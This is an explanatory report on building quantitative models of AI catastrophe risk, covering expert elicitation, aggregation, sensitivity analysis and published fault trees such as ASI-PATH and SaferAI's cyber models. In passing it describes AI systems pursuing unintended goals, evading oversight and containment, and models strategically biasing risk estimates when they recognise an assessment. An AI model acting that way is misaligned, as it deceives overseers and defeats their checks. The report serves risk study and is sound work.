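People sometimes rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Yudkowsky, in *Burdensome Details*, describes an experiment in which 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut help to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Doing both cannot be more likely, because every future in which he does both is one in which he supports unwed mothers. An expert who pictures a detailed story of an AI takeover might make the same mistake, and having to judge each step could correct it. Carlsmith similarly says, in a reply about his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many things it requires.

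Experiments on dividing up estimates give some support to both sides. In 1975 Scott Armstrong and colleagues found that people estimated unknown quantities more accurately when they answered questions about the parts and the researchers did the arithmetic. Splitting the question this way helped most when people knew little about the subject. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Armstrong found that multiplying parts improved estimates of quantities that were both extreme and uncertain, but often made estimates of other quantities worse.

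These experiments were about quantities, such as how much of a product people buy in a year, so their results may not apply to the probability of an AI catastrophe, even if it seems extreme and uncertain. Someone who can't guess the total may know the size of the population quite well, and an overestimate of one part can offset an underestimate of another. An expert on AI, though, may know no more about the steps than about the outcome. Errors are also less able to cancel when the steps are likely, since a step with a true probability of 0.98 can't be overestimated by more than 0.02 but can easily be underestimated by 0.10.

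Dividing the pathway also shows where people disagree, even if the total is unreliable. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises a 42% chance of all being true, while he gave them 21%. Given the first three, they put the chance of the last three all being true at 0.5%, while he put it at 25%. The two totals alone don't show that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that AI would advance quickly and that making it safe would be hard, but much more confident that people would contain the damage.

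### Conditional trees

A modeller can ask about individual events without multiplying a long chain of answers. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find events that would change their minds about AI risk, and arranged these events in conditional trees. At each branch, the expert gives the probability of the event, the probability of the final outcome if the event happens, and the probability of that outcome if it doesn't.

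*Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces one such tree, in which experts gave a 17% probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One question asks whether a "power-seeking warning shot", an early sign of danger, will occur by 2050. The experts gave it 54%, and put extinction at 23.4% if it happens and 10.5% if it does not. The overall probability is a weighted average:

(0.54 × 23.4%) + (0.46 × 10.5%) = 17.5%.

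This nearly matches the 17% they gave directly. An earlier warning sign, by 2030, would change their estimate even more, to 31.6% if it occurs and 14.3% if it does not. But the experts gave that sign a 37% probability, which implies an overall estimate of 20.7% rather than 17%. Averages across several people can disagree like this even if each person is consistent. Either way, the modeller can use the check to find which answers to revisit.

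Errors don't compound as they do in a chain, because the tree averages judgements of the whole outcome. An expert who understates both conditional probabilities by a tenth understates the total by a tenth, however many questions the tree has. But those judgements can contain all the biases of whole-outcome estimates, because the tree doesn't break down how extinction would happen.

The institute also used conditional probabilities from eight forecasters to measure how informative the questions were, meaning how much their answers would be expected to improve a forecast of extinction by 2100. The tree questions that would resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites (p = 0.025). This suggests that asking experts what would change their minds is a good way to find candidates for nodes, but it is not yet evidence of accuracy, because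 there were only eight forecasters and nobody can check the outcome until 2100.

### Which steps deserve a node

A step should have its own node if people could observe whether it has happened, if evidence bears on it separately, or if an intervention acts on it. Adding a node for a step that meets none of these conditions requires another estimate, which the expert could get wrong, and gives the modeller little useful information.

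People could observe damage of more than $1 trillion, so an expert who saw Carlsmith's fourth premise come true could revise her probabilities for the later premises. In the running example, "attackers defeat its safeguards" is another good candidate for a step, because testers can try to do so. Conditional questions are also easier to answer when the event is observable, since the expert can imagine reading about it in the news and ask herself what she would then believe.

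Evidence that bears on one step may have little bearing on the next. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, with separate entries for whether AI systems know they are AI systems and whether misaligned ones seek power. Experiments on current models can inform both, but they can't show whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith put at 95% and the superforecasters at 40%. That disagreement is largely about values, so the modeller should settle it when defining the top event and remove the premise from the chain.

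Modelers can usually also drop steps that are nearly certain given the earlier ones, as Kaufman did in a later version of his cryonics estimate. Leaving out ten steps with a true probability of 0.98 each makes the result about a fifth too high, because 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82. If an expert would have judged each of them at 0.90, keeping them multiplies the result by 0.35 instead of 0.82, which makes it less than half of what it should be.

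Interventions are a reason to keep steps separate even when experts find them hard to judge. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that measures against one scenario may make another worse. For example, restricting access to the most advanced models could reduce misuse but concentrate power. Suppose that in the running example a restriction cuts the probability that a dangerous model is widely available from 0.20 to 0.05. The probability of catastrophe falls from 0.059 to 0.045. But if governments keep the models for themselves, and the probability that their armed forces delegate decisions to AI rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the probability of catastrophe returns to 0.059. If the model had only one node per pathway, the expert would have to work out both effects in her head.

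## How should experts be questioned and their answers combined?

Even a model with well-chosen nodes will give poor results if two experts read the same question differently, or if the modeller combines their answers in a way neither would accept. The modeller has to decide how to word the questions, how the experts should work together, and how to combine their answers into one estimate.

### Settling the structure and the definitions

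The modeller should agree the diagram with the experts before asking for any numbers, because every new arrow changes the questions. To look for a missing arrow, the modeller can ask, "If you learned that an interstate crisis had begun, would you change your estimate that oversight fails?" If the expert says yes, the network needs an arrow or a common cause linking the two. Experts are much more comfortable with questions like this than with numerical ones, according to Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*

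Each state then needs a definition that would let a later observer tell whether it had occurred. "Oversight fails" doesn't have one yet. One expert may picture a single missed incident, and another the end of all human supervision. For the loss-of-control pathway over the years 2027 to 2036, the definitions might be:

- "AI systems pursue unintended goals" means that a deployed system works for at least a month towards a goal nobody gave it, as judged by investigators with full access to the records.
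- "Oversight fails" means that outside inspectors plant violations of a leading developer's rules and its monitoring misses more than half of them.
- "Loss of control" means that AI systems pursuing unintended goals cause more than a million deaths.

The inspectors are included so that the second definition applies to every row of the table. If oversight could fail only by missing a system with unintended goals, nobody could say whether oversight had failed in a world without such systems.

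A small ambiguity in a question can change the answers a lot. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play the experts in a study of ransomware, and the models' estimates of the ransom were too low. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, but the question was about the payment when the victim does pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median. They could find the mistake because each simulated expert had given reasons, so it makes sense to ask human experts for a sentence or two of explanation too.

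### Turning a table into questions

The relaxed table for loss of control has four rows. Two of them need no expert, because the definition of loss of control already rules it out if no system has unintended goals. The other two become:

1. "Suppose that in this period AI systems pursue unintended goals and oversight fails, and that you know nothing else about what happened. How likely is loss of control?"
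2. "Suppose instead that AI systems pursue unintended goals but oversight never fails an inspection, and that you know nothing else. How likely is loss of control?"

The words "you know nothing else" discourage the expert from silently assuming further facts.

Both questions run from cause to effect, which is usually the easier direction because the expert can imagine the conditions and ask what would follow. Some people know the reverse better. Someone who investigates accidents may know how often a failed safeguard turned out to belong to a developer in a hurry. The modeller can then use Bayes' rule. With the numbers from the earlier example of a rushed release, a 0.8 probability of a rush given a failure, a 0.1 probability of failure and a 0.2 probability of a rush give

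P(failure | rush) = 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4.

For each question, the expert should give a range as well as a best guess. To reduce overconfidence, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a four-part format: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. An expert might answer the first question with 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 80%.

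The range also helps the modeller interpret the best guess. People tend to report the value they find most likely, but the network's calculations require the mean of their beliefs. For rare events the two can differ greatly, because the true value has more room to be higher than lower. For example, a beta distribution (a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1) with parameters 2 and 20 peaks at 0.05 but has a mean of 0.09. If two independent steps both had this distribution, multiplying the peaks would give 0.0025, while multiplying the means would give 0.0083, more than three times as much.

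The modeller should then show the expert what her answers imply. With 0.50 and 0.02 in the table, about 16 in 1,000 futures end in loss of control, and oversight has failed in 91% of those. She may think that 16 is too few, or that 91% is too high because a capable system would often get past working oversight. The modeller can use either reaction to decide which answer to discuss again. The expert should revise the answer she no longer believes, not just any answer that moves the total in the right direction.

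Reviewers can also catch errors in other people's numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which the researchers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and their written justifications. He objected to all three. The test involved one person in a field with plenty of data, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone would notice a false probability of losing control of AI.

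### How many questions can an expert answer?

A Dutch team building a network for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus needed almost 3,000 probabilities, and two oncologists were the only usable source. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes more than a year of intermittent failure with the standard methods. When the doctors marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks attractively. Choosing between lotteries was slow, and some of the lotteries described unethical situations. Frequency questions can reduce some biases, but the doctors struggled to picture a hundred patients with the same rare combination of features. Experts asked about 1,000 possible futures may have similar trouble.

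The team's new method put each question in plain words beside its own vertical scale. The scale had both numbers and words, placed according to how people had ranked and compared the words in separate studies:

| Words on the scale | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| (Almost) certain | 100% |
| Probable | 85% |
| Expected | 75% |
| Fifty-fifty | 50% |
| Uncertain | 25% |
| Improbable | 15% |
| (Almost) impossible | 0% |

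Questions about the same situation appeared together, so the doctors didn't have to keep imagining new patients. They gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour and said the method was much easier than the ones they had used before. The team spent about ten hours preparing for each two-hour interview.

At that speed, the 198 entries in the running example with a merged pathway node would take little more than an hour, instead of 16 hours at five minutes each. But the doctors could draw on patients they had treated. Their answers were also rough, mostly rounded to the nearest 5%, and the team planned to refine the important ones later. In a first trial, the network's most likely cancer stage matched the recorded one for 94 of 155 patients.

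The scale would also need changing for AI catastrophe. It has little room for probabilities close to 0 or 1, which the doctors said they never wanted to express. Pathways with probabilities of 0.01 to 0.03 would all fall in the small gap between "(almost) impossible" and "improbable". The scale puts "improbable" at 15%, but the doctors used the word for 5% or less. A scale for rare events could have equally spaced marks at 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on.

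The doctors invented a shortcut: they would say that patients with one kind of tumour were "10% worse off" than patients with another, instead of judging the new row from scratch. The team took this to mean that 10% of the patients at each stage would move to the next one. If a modeller of AI risk had probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for no harm, minor harm, serious harm and catastrophe, the same rule would change them to 0.36, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.12. The expert makes one judgement instead of three, but the rule assumes that the new condition affects every level in the same way.

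Experts work far more slowly when they also have to give ranges and reasons. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, 50 estimates in all, and then revise them in a second round. The work took weeks or months, and some answers suggest lapses of attention. One expert's estimate was a third of the starting value in the briefing, although the question was about how much AI would help attackers. Another gave the same answer for all five levels. A modeller can check for such answers after the first session, while the expert still remembers what she meant.

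### Protocols for groups

Established procedures for questioning a group of experts differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and who decides the final number.

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts privately give estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over two or more rounds. They never have to meet, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. But a typical three-round study takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz.

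IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified Delphi method. Experts answer alone, compare their answers and reasons as a group, then answer again in private. The modeller combines the second answers. The experts don't have to agree; the discussion mainly lets them discover that they have read a question differently or that one of them knows something the others don't. Murray and colleagues had experienced forecasters run their discussion, which helps when specialists know the subject well but rarely think in probabilities.

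In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts give private judgements, discuss them, and then try to agree on one distribution. It should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Their reasons are recorded, which helps anyone who wants to challenge the result later. But a confident speaker or a clumsy facilitator can distort the result more than in Delphi, and experts who disagree about whether AI will escape human control may be unable to agree on a distribution.

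Roger Cooke's classical model gives some experts more weight than others. The experts first answer "seed" questions, whose answers the modeller knows but they don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that she is 90% sure contains the truth. She earns weight if her ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time, and more weight if they are also narrow. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the model in 2017 by using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. On a measure combining accuracy and narrowness, performance-based weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies.

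Seed questions for AI could include unpublished benchmark scores or the number of security incidents in a given month. They are a good test of whether an expert's ranges are too narrow, but it is less clear that someone who predicts benchmark scores well can also judge whether humanity will lose control of AI. The modeller could show experts their results before the main questions and still weight everyone equally.

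BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) was designed to help groups draw the network, which none of these four methods covers. Group members work alone on the variables, then the arrows, then the probabilities, and see each other's work after each stage, while a facilitator assembles a shared network. In an experiment that Kevin Korb and colleagues published in 2020, 25 teams using BARD did much better on three reasoning problems than 58 people working alone with ordinary office software. Some of that advantage probably came from working in a team, although an earlier experiment by the same researchers found that building networks helps individuals too. The problems also had correct answers that participants could work out from the information provided, unlike questions about AI catastrophe.

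A modeller can combine these protocols, using BARD's stages for the structure and IDEA for the numbers, with seed questions before either. No protocol will correct a mistake that the whole panel shares, so the choice of experts matters too. Jackson and colleagues report that few experts know both a risk domain and AI, and that participants in their workshop were unsure whether good general forecasters could replace such experts on technical questions.

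### Averaging the answers or averaging the steps

Suppose a pathway has two steps. One expert gives both steps a probability of 0.9, and the other gives both 0.1. The first expert's probability for the pathway is 0.81 and the second's is 0.01, so the average is 0.41. But if the modeller first averages the experts' probabilities for each step, both steps get 0.5, and the pathway gets 0.25.

Averaging the two experts' final answers assumes that one of them is right about both steps, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Averaging their answers for each step assumes that who is right about the first step is independent of who is right about the second.

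The gap of 0.16 is the same as the effect of a common cause. If a hidden node, "the first expert is right", has probability 0.5 and raises the probability of each step from 0.1 to 0.9, the common-cause formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.16. The two methods also give different probabilities for the second step once the first has occurred. Under the package view it rises to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, because the first expert now looks more credible, while with averaged steps it stays at 0.5.

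Why the experts disagree determines whether the modeller should average their answers at each step or only their final answers. If one expert expects much more capable AI than the other, that belief affects every step, and the modeller should average the final answers. If they disagree about armed forces for one reason and about interstate crises for an unrelated one, averaging at each step is more reasonable.

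Averaging experts' probabilities for each step can also produce a pathway probability that none of them believes. Suppose a pathway has two steps, and one expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both put the pathway at 0.09, but the averages are 0.5 for each step, which multiply to 0.25.

Murray and colleagues keep each expert's answers together. Their simulation picks one expert at random, draws every quantity from that person's answers, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. This only works if every expert answers every question. If a historian judges the probability of a crisis and a security tester judges whether attackers can defeat a model's safeguards, the modeller must combine their answers step by step and can represent dependence between the steps only with arrows in the network.

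The combined estimate also depends on which average the modeller uses. If eight experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01 and a ninth puts it at 0.5, the mean is 0.064 and the median is 0.01. The ninth expert's answer accounts for most of the mean, but the median would be the same if she had said 0.02. Neither average summarises this panel well, so the modeller should publish the individual answers too.

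### When experts reject each other's structure

Averaging experts' probabilities won't help if they disagree about the diagram itself, but a more general structure can sometimes accommodate their different views. For example, experts who disagree about whether one cause can be enough for loss of control or both are required can use the same relaxed table, because an AND gate is a relaxed table containing only ones and zeros. Similarly, an expert who thinks an arrow doesn't belong can enter the same probability for both states of the parent.

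If no shared structure works, the modeller can build a separate model for each view. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at their workshop that the field should expect to need several models. They compare this to weather forecasting, where forecasters weight models by how well they have predicted past weather. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record, so any weights would have to come from judgement. It is probably better to show the models' results side by side than to combine them.

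Two models can give different totals and still support the same decision. In the running example, the probability of catastrophe is 0.059 if systems with unintended goals have no effect on oversight, and 0.088 if they try to evade it. Here is how much two measures would lower it in each model:

| Measure | Goals don't affect oversight | Systems evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the probability that oversight fails | 0.015 | 0.029 |
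| Halve the probability that attackers defeat safeguards | 0.010 | 0.009 |

Better oversight ranks first in both columns, so a funder choosing between the two measures at equal cost doesn't need to settle the argument about evasion. A regulator would need to settle it to know whether the risk exceeds 0.07.

### Deciding which answers deserve more time

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the result changes when an input does. In its simplest form, the modeller sets one probability to the lowest value the expert finds plausible, then to the highest, and leaves the others at their best guesses. With invented ranges for the running example, the results are:

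| Cause | Best guess | Range | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model is widely available | 0.20 | 0.15–0.25 | 0.054–0.064 |
| Attackers defeat its safeguards | 0.10 | 0.05–0.30 | 0.049–0.097 |
| AI systems pursue unintended goals | 0.10 | 0.02–0.40 | 0.036–0.146 |
| Oversight fails | 0.30 | 0.10–0.60 | 0.040–0.088 |
| Armed forces delegate decisions to AI | 0.10 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.054–0.068 |
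| An interstate crisis occurs | 0.10 | 0.08–0.12 | 0.057–0.061 |

The probability of unintended goals changes the result more than twice as much as any other input, so it deserves the most discussion. Another hour on interstate crises would be wasted unless the expert was wrong to give such a narrow range for them.

Changing one input at a time misses the effect of changing several together. If unintended goals and failed oversight are both at the top of their ranges, the probability of catastrophe is 0.26, whereas adding their separate effects would give 0.18. The table also covers only what is in the model. A leak of 0.05 for unlisted pathways would raise the total to 0.106, a larger increase than five of the six causes can produce.

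Some evidence suggests that rough probabilities can be good enough. Malcolm Pradhan and colleagues added random errors to the probabilities in three medical networks with 42, 146 and 245 nodes, then checked how well the networks diagnosed simulated patients. Henrion and colleagues summarise the results. Even at the lowest level of noise, an error of typical size could turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. The networks' performance got worse as the errors grew, but surprisingly little. Errors in the links between diseases and symptoms reduced performance the most.

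A forecast of AI catastrophe is unlikely to be this robust. A network for medical diagnosis uses test results, and strong evidence can push the diagnosis close to certainty despite errors in the tables. A model of a future catastrophe has little evidence of this kind. An error of the size described above would raise the probability of unintended goals from 0.10 to 0.53 or lower it to 0.01, and would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.059 to 0.18 or lower it to 0.03. Henrion and colleagues warn that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive. They also tested random errors, whereas experts may all err in the same direction.

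Their measure of success was also lenient, because it was the average probability given to the correct diagnosis, and errors that cancel out don't affect an average. If patients have a 0.7 chance of having a disease, a system that always assigns 0.7 scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 (Henrion and colleagues print 0.56). A system that randomly assigns 1.0 half the time and 0.4 the other half gets the same score. Over many patients the two look equally good, but someone who has to make a single decision would much prefer the first.

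Value of information also takes into account the decision that the model will inform. Suppose a government can halve the probability that oversight fails, at a cost it considers as bad as a 0.02 increase in the probability of catastrophe. It thinks there is a 5/6 chance that the probability of unintended goals is 0.04 and a 1/6 chance that it is 0.40, which averages 0.10. Ignoring overlap with other pathways, the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. This is less than 0.02, so on current information the government shouldn't take the measure.

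If research showed that the true figure was 0.40, the measure would prevent 0.06, for a net gain of 0.04. If it showed 0.04, the government would still do nothing. The research is therefore worth 1/6 × 0.04, or about 0.007, in reduced probability of catastrophe. If the measure cost only 0.005, the government should take it even if the true figure were 0.04, because it would still prevent 0.006. The research would then be worth nothing to this decision, although the government would be just as uncertain as before.

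Modellers can also save time with simpler rules. Murray and colleagues don't ask how much AI would raise a step's probability of success if it is already at least 85%, because AI could multiply it by at most 1.18. This rule is sensible for one step, but the omissions compound. If an attack had five steps, each with an 85% probability of success, and AI made them all certain, the attack's probability of success would be 2.25 times as high.

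### Can language models stand in for experts?

Answering thousands of questions would tire a human expert but not a language model, so researchers have tried simulating experts. They describe several experts to one model, such as a malware analyst and a threat-intelligence officer, and ask it to answer as each.

Murray and colleagues compared five simulated experts with nine human ones on the same ransomware model. For probabilities, the simulated answers were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the model, so although the two groups agreed on most of the inputs, the human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

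Lorenz and Fritz repeated that study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both of which newer models have since replaced. They again found close agreement on probabilities and disagreement on quantities. But when the question assumed that attackers had more capable AI, Opus 4.1 expected it to help them more than the humans did, so simulated experts aren't reliably too cautious. In an earlier study of malware, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by nearly 17, so closeness to a human panel is a weak test of a simulated expert.

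In some of Lorenz and Fritz's tests, where the correct answers were known, the models predicted how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. Their predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. Most of this skill disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. The models seem to have relied on prior information about particular agents, and no such information exists for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The ranges the models gave contained the right answer only 39% to 80% of the time.

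The opinions of five simulated experts are also not independent. Different personas on the same language model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by 0.5 after seeing a summary of each other's answers. The same persona on two different models differed by more than 4 points in both rounds. A modeller who wants to know how uncertain the answers are should therefore compare first-round answers from different developers' models.

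The more fundamental objection is that the systems being assessed would supply the estimates. Jackson and colleagues call this circular, and worry that more capable models may recognise an assessment and strategically bias their answers. A model with unintended goals would have a reason to give such goals a low probability, and its agreement with human experts about ransomware wouldn't reveal that bias. Using models from several developers helps only if they don't share the problem. The objection is weaker for questions about interstate crises, where the model isn't judging itself, but its answer may still repeat published human estimates from its training data.

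These problems matter less if the modeller uses simulated experts to test the questions rather than to answer them. Before the panel meets, a language model can attempt the two loss-of-control questions under several personas and explain its reasoning. If half of the explanations treat "oversight never fails an inspection" as proof that nothing can go wrong, human experts may well read it that way too, and the modeller can fix the wording before the panel sees it.

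## How have published models of AI risk made these choices?

Few published models of AI risk combine a detailed structure with elicited numbers. Touzet and colleagues observe that researchers often build scenarios and estimate risks in separate streams of work. Carlsmith gave probabilities for a chain of only six premises, and users of the AI Safety Camp tree supply their own. Two detailed diagrams, one from 2016 and one from 2021 to 2022, were published without a full set of probabilities.

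### ASI-PATH, a fault tree without numbers

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree called ASI-PATH. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, which is an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The tree covers one way this could happen, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, the seed AI becomes a superintelligence (a "takeoff"), and the superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power disastrously.

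An AND gate below the top event joins six conditions:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- people create a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Most of the gates further down are OR gates. A seed AI, for example, could be a new design, a copy of a whole human brain, or something else. Copying a brain needs an AND gate, because someone has to scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital description and run the simulation.

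The first two conditions overlap. Barrett and Baum describe a seed AI as one capable of becoming superintelligent, so people can create one only if superintelligence is possible. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.5 that superintelligence is possible and 0.4 that people will create a seed AI. Her second answer already allows for the chance that superintelligence is impossible, so multiplying the two gives 0.2, half the probability she assigns to both conditions holding. The modeller would have to ask for the probability of the second condition assuming the first holds, which for her is 0.8.

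The paper is also ambiguous about how containment fails. It first describes containment as failing if either the limits on the takeoff or the containment of the superintelligence fails, then as failing if a takeoff occurs and nothing contains the result. If the two failures are independent, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, containment fails with probability 0.60 under the first (OR) version and 0.10 under the second (AND) version. The AND version fits the paper's definition of containment, which covers any measure that stops the AI from gaining decisive power, so one successful measure is enough.

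Limits on the takeoff have their own OR gate, with one branch for a fast takeoff and one for a slow takeoff. A single AI's takeoff can't be both fast and slow, so one node with the states "none", "slow" and "fast" would be better. If the probabilities are 0.3 for fast and 0.4 for slow, an OR gate with independent inputs gives 0.58, but the correct total is 0.70.

The tree is most detailed on attempts to make the AI's goals safe. People could rely on mathematical proof, training the AI during the takeoff, or some other approach. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can happen before or during the takeoff. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom nodes for one of the six conditions, and an expert would struggle to give many of them separate probabilities.

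In another version of this part of the tree, Barrett and Baum label two gates "AND/OR?" because they don't know which is right. One joins four safety measures that developers could build into a seed AI. Suppose each measure fails with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough, safety fails only when all four do, with probability 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008. If all four are necessary, safety fails when any one does, with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76. Doubling each measure's failure probability to 0.6 raises the first result only to 0.13, so better estimates of the four probabilities would help much less than knowing which gate is right.

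Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates its own probability. An expert who thinks AND and OR are equally likely would then get 0.38, the average of the results under the two gates. The modeller should report both results along with the average, because 0.38 is not the result under either gate.

The diagram also includes five interventions, such as review boards for risky research and efforts to encourage safety research, with arrows from each to the events it could affect. A review board has a separate arrow to each kind of seed AI project, since it might stop a large laboratory project more easily than an AI that emerges from existing networks. An effective board would lower several probabilities together, which makes it a common cause. Anyone quantifying the tree would need to calculate it once with the board and once without it.

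Barrett and Baum left the numbers out because many of the parameters are highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have needed much more research. They think the diagram can still show which early events to monitor and where research would help. The diagram cannot represent a catastrophe from misuse, war, or an AI that never improves itself. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the sake of the analysis, that humanity's loss of control over its future is not in itself a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith gave a 95% probability that a similar loss would be a catastrophe.

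### Mapping a whole debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (2021 to 2022) produced a much broader model. Starting from an earlier diagram of disagreements among AI safety researchers, its team linked hypotheses about how people might build advanced AI, how fast it might improve, whether safety research would help and how humans might lose control. They built the model in software that could accept probabilities.

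A map of this kind is hard to quantify fully. Some of its nodes represent positions in a debate, such as which historical analogy fits AI best. No later observer could establish that an analogy had "occurred", so the modeller can't write the kind of definition that "oversight fails" needed. Almost everything in a debate is also connected to everything else, so nodes have many parents. A yes-or-no hypothesis that depends on eight others needs 256 separate probabilities.

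Meyer (2025) worked on automating this kind of map by building models from written texts. Automation could save a great deal of reading, but it doesn't remove the structural choices. Writers rarely list the things they consider independent. If a program draws only the arrows a text mentions, each missing arrow adds an independence assumption that the writer may never have made.

Anyone combining several texts must also decide which nodes describe the same event. One writer's "monitoring fails" and another's "reviewers miss the problem" might be one event or two. Suppose each has a probability of 0.1 and a catastrophe requires both. If they are independent events, the probability of both is 0.01, but merging them gives 0.1. Treating a single event as two independent ones causes the reverse error, giving 0.01 instead of 0.1. A program that merges nodes with similar wording can make a tenfold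 error in either direction, so a person should check every merger that feeds an AND gate.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

The research organisation SaferAI went much further towards quantification in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out its method, and Murray and colleagues apply it to cyberattacks. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios.
2. Divide each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
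3. Estimate the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose tests that indicate how capable an AI system is.
5. Ask how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

A scenario consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Five levels of attacker, 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and seven types of attack give 560 combinations. The team removed near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and cases where they expected AI to make little difference. They favoured kinds of attack that have been common in the past.

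Nine scenarios remained, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, so the team can compare how much AI helps attackers against small and large organisations.

Each scenario has its own model, and the result is an amount of money instead of the probability of a top event:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

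In an invented example, 100 attackers each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by 50%, the damage would rise to about $51 million a year, because 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1. Separating the number of attackers from the number of attempts per attacker is useful because AI could attract new attackers, speed up existing ones, or both.

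Measuring damage also avoids much of the trouble with overlapping pathways. Expected damages of $10 million and $5 million add up to $15 million whether or not the two scenarios tend to happen together, provided no attack counts under both. Probabilities don't add this way, so a modeller who wants the probability of at least one catastrophe still has to account for overlap.

Within a scenario, however, multiplying averages can give the wrong result if the factors depend on each other, as in the earlier example of a three-step attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that more people might attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed. Its models don't capture this dependence. Suppose there are either 100 attackers, each with a 1% chance of success, or 300, each with a 3% chance, and both cases are equally likely. If each attacker tries once, the expected number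 of successes is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but multiplying the averages gives 200 × 0.02 = 4.

### How finely SaferAI divides an attack

For the probability of success, Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 broad tactics, each with more specific techniques. They decided against drawing a detailed tree of attacks on one typical computer network because no single network represents a whole class of targets, data on particular networks are sparse, and the tree might need more judgements than experts could supply.

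The team gives a tactic a node only if failing at it would stop the attack. Every tactic must therefore succeed, so an AND gate joins them. When the team splits a tactic into techniques, they use one of three gates. AND means the attacker needs every technique. OR means any one is enough and the attacker can try them all. CHOICE means any one is enough but the attacker can try only one.

The CHOICE gate serves the same purpose as the "mode of transport" node in the car and train example. Suppose two techniques would succeed with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. If the attacker can try both and the outcomes are independent, an OR gate gives a 0.58 probability of success. If the attacker has to pick one, the probability is 0.35 when they are equally likely to pick either, and at most 0.4, when they always pick the better one.

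*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives arguments for and against splitting steps. Small steps are easier to think about, match the narrow skills that AI tests measure, and show which defences would help most. But an expert who judges a large step can draw on every route she knows, whereas a list of routes will miss some. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the small steps, so their combined answers don't describe any coherent attack.

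The team's rule is to split steps until an expert can estimate each one and the model captures the different ways AI could help. They stop earlier if a step nearly always succeeds, if nobody knows how attackers would carry it out, or if records exist only for the whole step, not its parts. They also leave out steps whose failure an earlier step already covers. Applying this last rule to ASI-PATH would have revealed the overlap between its first two conditions.

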